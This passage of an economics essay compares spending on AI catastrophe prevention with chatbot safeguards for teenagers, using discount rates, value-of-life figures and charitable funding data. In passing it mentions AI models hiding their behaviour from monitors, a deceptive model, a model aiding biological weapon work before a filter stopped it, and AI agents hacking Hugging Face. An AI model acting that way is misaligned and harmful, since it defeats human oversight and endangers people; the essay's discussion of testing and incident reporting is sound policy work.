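Ordinary discounting removes nearly all the weight of future lives. Suppose that 130 million babies are born every year forever, which is about the current number. At a 3% discount rate, those future lives together count as about 4.3 billion present ones, roughly half the number of people alive now. At 2% they count as 6.5 billion, and at 0.1% as 130 billion. If the value of each life rises by 2% a year, the 3% rate effectively becomes 1% and the total is 13 billion. The longtermist argument therefore depends on a discount rate on lives very close to zero, and most longtermists think that pure time preference should be zero because a person's date of birth has no moral importance.

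Even then, extinction risk limits how long humanity is likely to last. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that high estimates of the risk weaken the longtermist case unless the risk later falls sharply. Toby Ord's estimates, on which Shulman and Thornley rely, imply a chance of existential catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war of about 13% this century. If that risk continued in every later century, humanity would last about eight centuries on average, long enough for about 100 billion births. That is a dozen times the present population, but far fewer than the trillions that make a one-in-a-billion reduction worth paying for. Longtermists who think the danger is temporary can answer this objection, because surviving the next century or two would then secure a very long future.

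Many people reject the argument at an earlier step. On one view, an action is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. This fits the usual practice in cost-benefit analysis, which values benefits by what people would pay for them, since nobody can pay to be born. But a policy that makes the distant future miserable would also change who meets whom, and so who is born. The people living in that future would not exist without the policy, so it would not have harmed them if their lives were still worth living. Most people think such a policy would still be wrong. Others doubt that future lives will be good, and some longtermists put more weight on preventing future suffering than on ensuring that future people exist.

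### Why Shulman and Thornley keep it out of policy

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but don't want governments to base policy on it. Their main reason is that it would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people alive today in return for tiny reductions in existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. A government that applied longtermism literally might pay scientists large salaries not to work on slightly risky technologies, or train people to live permanently in underground colonies. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care. Voters would not accept this, so a democratic government could not sustain the policy.

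They also think it would achieve little. The most promising measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The combined risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance removes 0.5 percentage points. Monitoring wastewater for new germs would also remove 0.5 points on its own if it halved the second chance, but only 0.25 if the safer research is already in place.

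This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it doesn't show how quickly returns diminish. The $400 billion package removes 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of a 1.85% risk, so at least 73% of the risk would remain. Shulman and Thornley would also fund every other measure that passed the cost-benefit test, but they don't estimate how much risk would then remain. If a second package removed as much risk for ten times the money, it might fail the test while a longtermist would insist on it. The two policies would then leave noticeably different levels of risk.

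The appeal to voters is also open to question. People who aren't yet born have no vote and no money, and governments sometimes protect those who can't speak for themselves even when doing so is unpopular. Regulators don't value a child's life by what the child could pay. Still, a policy that the next government would cancel does little for future generations. Shulman and Thornley also give a moral reason for the appeal, which is respect for the preferences of fellow citizens.

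Shulman and Thornley give longtermism a smaller role. Some projects, such as well-supplied refuges whose occupants could rebuild civilisation after a disaster, would do little for people alive today and would fail a test that counts only present lives. Shulman and Thornley propose adding what citizens would pay for such projects for moral reasons, following a 2017 article by Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein. The US Department of Justice reasoned similarly when it noted that a rule on access for disabled people would be worthwhile even if people who don't use wheelchairs valued it at only pennies each. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for refuges, the government could spend up to $1.65 billion a year on them.

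Shulman and Thornley answer the worry that altruism counts a benefit twice by arguing that future generations won't pay for the refuges, so there is no cost to set against the benefit. The $5 figure is harder to defend. It is hypothetical, and survey answers vary so little with the size of a benefit that an average of $5 for refuges might reflect general goodwill more than a considered value.

A government that counts people's willingness to pay to help others when it values refuges also has to count it when it values preventing present harms. Americans who would pay $5 a year to help distant generations might well pay as much to protect other people's teenagers from harmful chatbots, and the total would be about 16 times the cost of a $100 million safeguard.

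Counting future generations raises a similar problem of consistency. A 16-year-old who survives a crisis may have children and grandchildren, so a government that counts the descendants that catastrophe victims would have had should count the teenager's too. Longtermists can reply that when one person dies, other families largely determine how many people live in later centuries, but after extinction nobody is left to have children. This reply justifies special treatment for extinction, but not for a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people and leaves survivors who could repopulate the world.

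## How the method changes what gets funded

Under one ordinary set of assumptions, a chatbot safeguard and the $400 billion package against catastrophe are almost equally worthwhile. Changing a single assumption can make the safeguard look almost nine times better. The table gives each programme's benefit-cost ratio under six sets of assumptions. The safeguard costs $100 million a year and averts the deaths of twenty 16-year-olds, both invented figures. Twenty deaths is about 1% of the suicides among Americans aged 14 to 18 in 2021. The package, from Shulman and Thornley, lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points in every row except the last.

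| Assumptions | Chatbot safeguard | Catastrophe package |
|---|---|---|
| $7 million VSL, catastrophe in year 10, 7% discount rate | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| $14.1 million VSL, year 10, 7% | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| $100,000 per QALY, year 10, all years discounted at 3% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| $7 million VSL, year 30, 7% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| $7 million VSL, year 30, 2% | 1.4 | 1.75 |
| $7 million VSL, year 10, 7%, risk cut of 0.01 points | 1.4 | 0.16 |

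At a $7 million VSL, the safeguard's benefit is $140 million a year at any discount rate, because it saves lives in the year the company pays for it. The package's benefit is $1.27 trillion before discounting. A 7% discount rate roughly halves that if the benefit arrives in ten years and divides it by 7.6 if it arrives in thirty.

### Which assumptions change the order

Raising the VSL increases both ratios by the same proportion. Using $14.1 million instead of $7 million doubles them, and the package's ratio remains slightly higher. At $100,000 per QALY, both ratios fall below 1, so neither programme passes a benefit-cost test, but the package's ratio is still higher.

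Using different prices for the two programmes does change their order. A government that valued suicide prevention as health systems do, and catastrophe prevention as transport regulators do, would get 0.6 for the safeguard and 1.6 for the package. If it swapped the methods, the same programmes would get 1.4 and 0.8. Each office could defend its own valuation as standard practice.

The ranking also depends on when the catastrophe would happen. At a 7% discount rate, the package stays ahead only if its benefits arrive within about 12 years, while at 2% the limit is about 41 years. Two officials who agree that the danger is 30 years away can therefore rank the programmes differently if they use different discount rates. The year-30 rows are unfavourable to the package because they assume that the government pays everything now for protection that comes 30 years later.

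The ranking depends most on how well the programmes work. The package falls behind if it cuts the risk by less than about 0.087 points, rather than the assumed 0.1. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points a better estimate, which would raise the ratio in the top row to about 8. The safeguard moves ahead if it averts 24 deaths a year, rather than the assumed 20. The top row is effectively a tie, because nobody has measured either effect and no existing evidence could distinguish 20 deaths from 24.

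Counting foreign lives breaks the tie in the package's favour. If every life counts equally, the package's ratio rises to about 40 and the safeguard's to about 11. The safeguard's figure assumes that Americans are one in eight of the people it protects and that it works equally well everywhere, so it averts 160 deaths a year.

### Why the higher ratio does not always win

A ratio does not show the size of a programme. In the top row, the safeguard produces a net benefit of $40 million a year and the package produces $246 billion in all. A government that can raise whatever money it needs should fund both, because both ratios exceed 1. It needs to rank them only when money is short, and it should then compare what the next dollar would achieve in each.

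GiveWell (2021), a nonprofit that researches charities and directs donors' money to them, gives the example of a charity that could spend $1 million on malaria nets where the disease is most common and save 200 lives, at $5,000 each. Another $2 million, spent where malaria is rarer, would save 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average across the full $3 million is about $6,700 per life. The last $2 million would be better spent at another charity that saves lives for $7,000 each, even though that is more than the malaria charity's average.

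The same reasoning applies to the package. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best half of its measures deliver three-quarters of the cut in risk. Under the assumptions in the top row, that half has a ratio of 2.4 and the other half 0.8. The safeguard, with a ratio of 1.4, should then be funded after the better half and before the weaker half, even though its ratio is lower than the whole package's. A government could also pay for the safeguard by cutting 0.025% from the package.

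Whether a measure is worth funding also depends on who shares the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, Americans would get about 65 cents of benefit for each dollar spent, so the United States should not fund it alone. If a group of countries split the cost, each could gain more than it spends.

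### What GiveWell pays to save a life

Charitable funders face these choices every year, and their methods differ a good deal from regulators'. GiveWell (2026) reports that it directed $427 million to charities and other programmes in 2025 and expects the money to save about 86,000 lives. It estimates that saving a life costs from $3,500 with vitamin A supplements to $5,500 with malaria nets.

GiveWell needs a common scale because some of its grants save lives and others raise incomes or treat disabilities. It assigns each outcome a "moral weight", measured in units equal to the value of doubling what a very poor person consumes for a year. GiveWell (2025) values preventing a death at 134 units for a five-year-old, 86 for a 40-year-old, 84 for a newborn and 12 for somebody over 80.

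These weights have changed a lot. In early 2019 they reflected the views of GiveWell's staff, who assigned 48 units to preventing a child's death and 85 to preventing an adult's. That year GiveWell paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, who valued young children's lives much more highly than adults'. GiveWell then set both weights at 100, and later adjusted them by age using a survey of about 70 of its largest donors. It calls the result unsatisfactory and unfinished.

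The weights imply a price. A programme at GiveWell's benchmark produces about 0.003 units per dollar, which is roughly what giving cash to very poor people achieves. GiveWell has funded only programmes at least six times as good as this since May 2026, so the most it will pay for the life of a five-year-old, if the programme has no other benefits, is:

highest price = moral weight ÷ (6 × 0.003) = 134 ÷ 0.018 ≈ $7,400

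For a 40-year-old the figure is about $4,800. In November 2025, when GiveWell (2025) required programmes to be eight times as good as the benchmark, the limit for a five-year-old was about $5,600. It has since risen by a third because GiveWell had more money to spend and could fund slightly less effective programmes, not because it decided that children's lives were worth more. The limit is like a health system's cost-effectiveness threshold, which also depends on the budget.

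At the benchmark, without the sixfold requirement, 134 units are worth about $45,000 given to the very poor. This is the closest thing in GiveWell's method to a VSL. It falls within the range of three estimates in IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?*, which put the value of preventing the death of a child under five at $38,000 to $115,000. It is also less than 1% of any official American VSL, largely because people with more money will pay more for safety. GiveWell says it has not yet used the growing number of VSL studies from poorer countries.

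The next table puts the two programmes on GiveWell's terms, without discounting.

| Programme | Cost per expected death avoided |
|---|---|
| GiveWell's top charities | $3,500 to $5,500 |
| Catastrophe package, risk cut of 0.5 points, all lives | $18,000 |
| Catastrophe package, risk cut of 0.1 points, all lives | $90,000 |
| Catastrophe package, risk cut of 0.1 points, American lives only | $2.2 million |
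| Chatbot safeguard, 20 deaths averted | $5 million |

All of these costs are below HHS's VSL of $14.1 million, but only the charities' costs are below GiveWell's limit. If a donor could choose freely between the safeguard and malaria nets, the nets would save about a thousand times as many people for the same money.

Critics have used this gap to argue against economic models of AI risk. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), used Jones's results to argue for at least a thousandfold increase in spending. A commenter replied that charities save lives for about $5,000 each, roughly 1/2,000 of the VSL in Jones's calculation. By that logic, the money would do far more good in global health.

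This is a good argument for an individual donor who cares about everyone equally. It is weaker against Jones, who was asking what a government should spend to protect its own citizens. The VSL measures the most that Americans would pay for their own safety, while $5,000 is what it costs to save a life in a poor country, so the two figures don't conflict. The argument also applies to the chatbot safeguard, much more strongly than to a package that protects the whole world.

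These comparisons can also favour catastrophe programmes too much. Shulman and Thornley criticise calculating a catastrophe programme's cost per life with future generations included, then comparing it with a threshold that officials use for ordinary medicine. Almost any measure against extinction would meet that threshold, and most voters would reject the total cost.

### Funders who decline to use one scale

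Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds both global health and work on AI risk. In health it uses a common scale much like GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) puts its minimum standard at roughly "2,000x". That means about $50 per year of healthy life under Peter Favaloro and Alexander Berger's 2021 framework, which values such a year at $100,000. Shulman and Thornley used the same $100,000 for a QALY, but because Coefficient Giving's budget is limited, it requires about 2,000 times as much benefit per dollar. By comparison, the chatbot safeguard would cost about $83,000 for each of a 16-year-old's 60 remaining years.

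To check that its standard matched GiveWell's, Coefficient Giving had researchers from both organisations assess samples of each other's grants. The researchers agreed closely about GiveWell's grants, which mostly pay for well-tested health programmes, but much less about Coefficient Giving's, which include riskier grants for policy and research. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's staff rated their organisation's grants about three times as highly as GiveWell's researchers did. Coefficient Giving gave both sets of views equal weight.

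Two groups with similar aims differed by a factor of three on the same grants, which is more than the gap between the programmes in the top row of the first table. Judgements about AI catastrophe rest on even less evidence. GiveWell commented on the exercise that estimates for speculative work are highly sensitive to assumptions that are very hard to estimate.

Coefficient Giving does not extend this scale to catastrophic risk. It divides its money among four "worldviews", or sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. One prioritises global health, and the others prioritise preventing global catastrophes, scientific progress and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* argues that these may have no common unit of value, not even saving a human life today. Coefficient Giving therefore allocates money according to how credible each worldview seems,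 and accepts that it will not do the most good by any single standard.

There is also a practical argument for spreading money across fields. Each field has only so many excellent opportunities, so a funder that puts everything into one will end up paying for mediocre projects there while good ones elsewhere go unfunded. Spreading the money also makes it easier to change course. The argument from diminishing returns is the stronger of the two, and it holds even for someone who believes in a common unit of value. Coefficient Giving's staff disagree about whether diversification has further benefits. Berger, its chief executive, saw some extra value in supporting GiveWell for the sake of diversification, while his colleague Otis Reid thought the comparison of returns already captured the benefits.

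The claim that harms have no common measure is most persuasive where people disagree about whose interests count, as they do about animals or people not yet born. It is much less persuasive for a teenager's suicide and a death in a pandemic, because both are deaths of living people, and someone who cares about preventing both can compare them. A funder that declines to state the relative value of preventing each still sets one when it divides its budget. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* makes this point about every policymaker, donor and foundation with limited resources.

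Coefficient Giving has committed $1 billion to GiveWell (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). At $5,000 a life, that saves 200,000 people. To save as many, $1 billion of AI safety grants would have to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0045 percentage points, or 1 in 22,000. An American regulator using the assumptions in the top row would break even with a reduction about a thirtieth as large. A donor who counts every life equally therefore has a stricter test for AI safety spending than a regulator does, because the donor could instead save lives for $5,000 each.

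In *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, Chappell (2024) likes the idea of dividing money among worldviews but doubts that Coefficient Giving's list of worldviews justifies its allocation. He thinks funders need a better reason for giving global health a large share when work on existential risk or animal welfare competes for the money. The Happier Lives Institute argues that even within global health, Coefficient Giving's way of trading health against income draws on opposing theories of wellbeing.

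Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a cross-cause model in 2023 that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk by estimating the years of healthy life each gains per $1,000. The model runs many simulations, drawing its inputs from ranges, and users choose how far into the future to count and how likely a project is to achieve nothing or to backfire.

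Regulators' cost-benefit analysis treats a certain saving of 20 lives and a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 20,000 as equally good, regardless of the chance of achieving nothing. A donor who wants to be fairly sure of making some difference will prefer the first option, because the second has a 999-in-1,000 chance of preventing no catastrophe. But the safeguard in the first option is less certain than it looks, since it might save nobody or even do harm.

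### What funders spend now

The best public tally of charitable money for AI safety is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which lists eleven funders as of about August 2026. Its figures add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million and $1 billion respectively. Many of the entries are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The tally also includes work on the welfare of AI systems and leaves out what AI companies and governments spend themselves.

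The recommendations from economic models are mostly far higher:

| Spending on AI risk | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Charitable funders, 2025 | About $550 million |
| Charitable funders, expected in 2026 | About $1.8 billion |
| AI measures in Shulman and Thornley's package | Up to $1 billion |
| Jones's quick estimate, with its units corrected | $33 billion |
| Jones's minimum, 1% of US GDP | Over $310 billion |
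| Jones's average over 10 million simulations, 8% of GDP | About $2.5 trillion |

Charitable funders are therefore spending more than Shulman and Thornley wanted the US government to spend on AI, but less than a hundredth of what Jones recommends. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, quotes him as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". That was a safe conclusion when Jones began. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* put global spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, and *The Economics of p(doom)* calculated the shortfall from spending of about $50 million in 2020. The gap is now much smaller, although these estimates use different methods, so the growth between them is only approximate.

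*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Anthropic has since gone public. If the owners gave away about 10% of these assets a year, all causes together would receive nearly $40 billion annually. Even if all of it went to AI safety, it would be about an eighth of Jones's minimum.

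A fast increase in funding may also be hard to use well. Coefficient Giving expected that practical constraints would prevent GiveWell from spending all of its 2026 grant that year, even though GiveWell has spent almost two decades finding places to put money. AI safety is a younger field, and its budget may have tripled in a year. Models such as Jones's allow for diminishing returns as budgets grow, but not for the time it takes to train researchers and set up organisations.

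Spending on chatbot users is much harder to count. OpenAI has offered grants for outside research three times in a year:

- In December 2025 it offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health, according to a copy of the announcement on the Longterm Wiki.
- In September 2026 it opened a $5 million fund for research on people aged 13 to 17, according to SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026).
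- In November 2026 it pledged $2 million to a research network on children and AI, in OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*.

Together these come to $9 million, about 0.5% of the expected charitable spending on AI safety in 2026. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance because it sets one company's research grants beside a whole field. OpenAI's main spending on protecting users goes to building safeguards, which these figures exclude. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a restricted version that has quiet hours and alerts parents to high-risk conversations. OpenAI automatically moves users it believes are under 18 into this version.

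No economist appears to have modelled how much to spend on protecting chatbot users, so there is no counterpart to Jones's 1%. As a rough ceiling, if 195 of the American teenagers who die by suicide each year had first shown some sign to a chatbot (the invented figure from the earlier calculation), preventing all those deaths would be worth about $2.7 billion a year at HHS's VSL. Sensible spending on that group would be far lower, since no safeguard works every time. By the same measure, the $9 million of research grants would be worthwhile if the findings eventually prevented a single death.

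Research paid for by the company under study is open to bias. OpenAI's $5 million fund sensibly rewards proposals that can produce trustworthy findings whether or not they favour AI companies, but OpenAI still chooses the winners. SmarterArticles also criticises the timing, because OpenAI released the teenage version three weeks before it invited researchers to apply. OpenAI planned to reach nearly every market within about two weeks, which left researchers little chance to run a randomised trial of the new protections.

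OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety in EMEA* lists a grant to Mental Health Innovations, the charity behind the Shout text line, to evaluate how well chatbots direct people to crisis services. This is one of OpenAI's smaller grants, and it addresses a gap that directly affects the benefit-cost ratio.

### Whether the two causes compete

People who work on present harms sometimes complain that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from them, and some who worry about extinction make the opposite complaint. Donors have had this argument most explicitly over global health. On an online forum, *Eric Dalva's Quick takes* criticized Coefficient Giving's decision to give more to GiveWell, arguing that donations to AI, biosecurity and several other causes will do more good over the next ten years. Someone replied that Coefficient Giving has much more to give away than the $1 billion for GiveWell,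 so that money might not reduce its funding for anything else.

Recent figures offer limited support for the reply. According to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), Coefficient Giving gave more than $1 billion in 2025 and was on course to give $2 billion in 2026. Its support for both GiveWell and AI safety grew. But this doesn't prove that the two budgets are independent, since each might have grown faster without the other. Once a funder has fixed its total for the year, giving more to one cause leaves less for the others.

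Chatbot safeguards compete less with work on catastrophic risk for funding, because AI companies pay for them out of their own revenue. The two causes are more likely to compete for things that money can't quickly increase, such as legislative time and experienced safety researchers. They don't seem to compete for public worry, judging by Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments.

Donors also have less control over the division than they might think. GiveWell notes that when someone gives to one of its charities, it can move its own money to another, so the gift may in effect pay for something else. It calls this "funging". A grant for research on teenagers can work the same way if it replaces money the company would have spent anyway. Finding out whether one cause is taking money from another therefore requires looking at total budgets, because the stated purpose of a single gift is weak evidence.

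Several organisations now cover both causes. Taylor says in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation, a nonprofit, expects to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on all its programmes. Its AI Resilience programme covers children's safety, preparation for biological threats, and independent testing of AI models. The programme's managers will have to decide how much each area should get, and a common price for an expected death avoided would be an obvious place to start. Because the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose products it wants others to test, outside assessment of its choices will matter.

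### Measures that help with both

Some spending reduces both kinds of risk, and assessing it against only one understates its value. The pandemic measures that Shulman and Thornley discuss are the best example, since preventing outbreaks on the scale of Covid-19 would be enough to justify them. No AI measure is as well documented, but incident reporting and independent testing come closest.

Esmer and Ozel, two business school professors, argue in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (2026) for a standard, independently verified system to track AI harms. It would give regulators the figures on suicide attempts that they lack. It could also record near misses, such as a model that helped somebody with part of a biological weapon before a filter stopped it. Those records would help forecasters, who now have little to rely on except opinion.

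Suppose, with invented figures, that a reporting system costs $20 million a year and each year leads companies to fix faults that would have caused two deaths. At a $7 million VSL, the benefit is $14 million, which is $6 million less than the cost. Under the assumptions in the top row of the first table, the system would make up the difference if it also lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 108 million for each year it ran. An agency that considered only chatbot harms would reject the system, while one that considered only catastrophe would have to justify the full $20 million with a guess about how much the system reduces that risk.

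Current laws do not suit both purposes. California's definition of a catastrophic risk leaves out individual suicides, and companion chatbot laws require referral counts, which would not provide information about weapons. A combined system would need separate categories for the two kinds of harm, with a lower threshold for suicide deaths and attempts and a confidential way to report dangerous technical details.

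Independent testing has similar advantages. An outside team with access to a new model can check how it answers a user in crisis, whether it helps with dangerous biology, and whether it hides its behaviour from monitors. The team has to negotiate access and build its testing tools only once. Specialist knowledge transfers less easily, because a clinician who can judge a reply to a suicidal teenager may not know how to detect a deceptive model.

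Money given to reduce distant risks has already helped in a present emergency. In July 2026, according to Smith, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research, an AI safety group that had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise would not exist without philanthropy, because government institutes have struggled to keep staff.

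Other measures serve only one cause, such as a refuge stocked for survivors of a global disaster or a larger budget for a text line that helps teenagers in distress now. A funder still has to decide how much to give each, and that decision depends on the guesses about effectiveness that changed the order in the first table.
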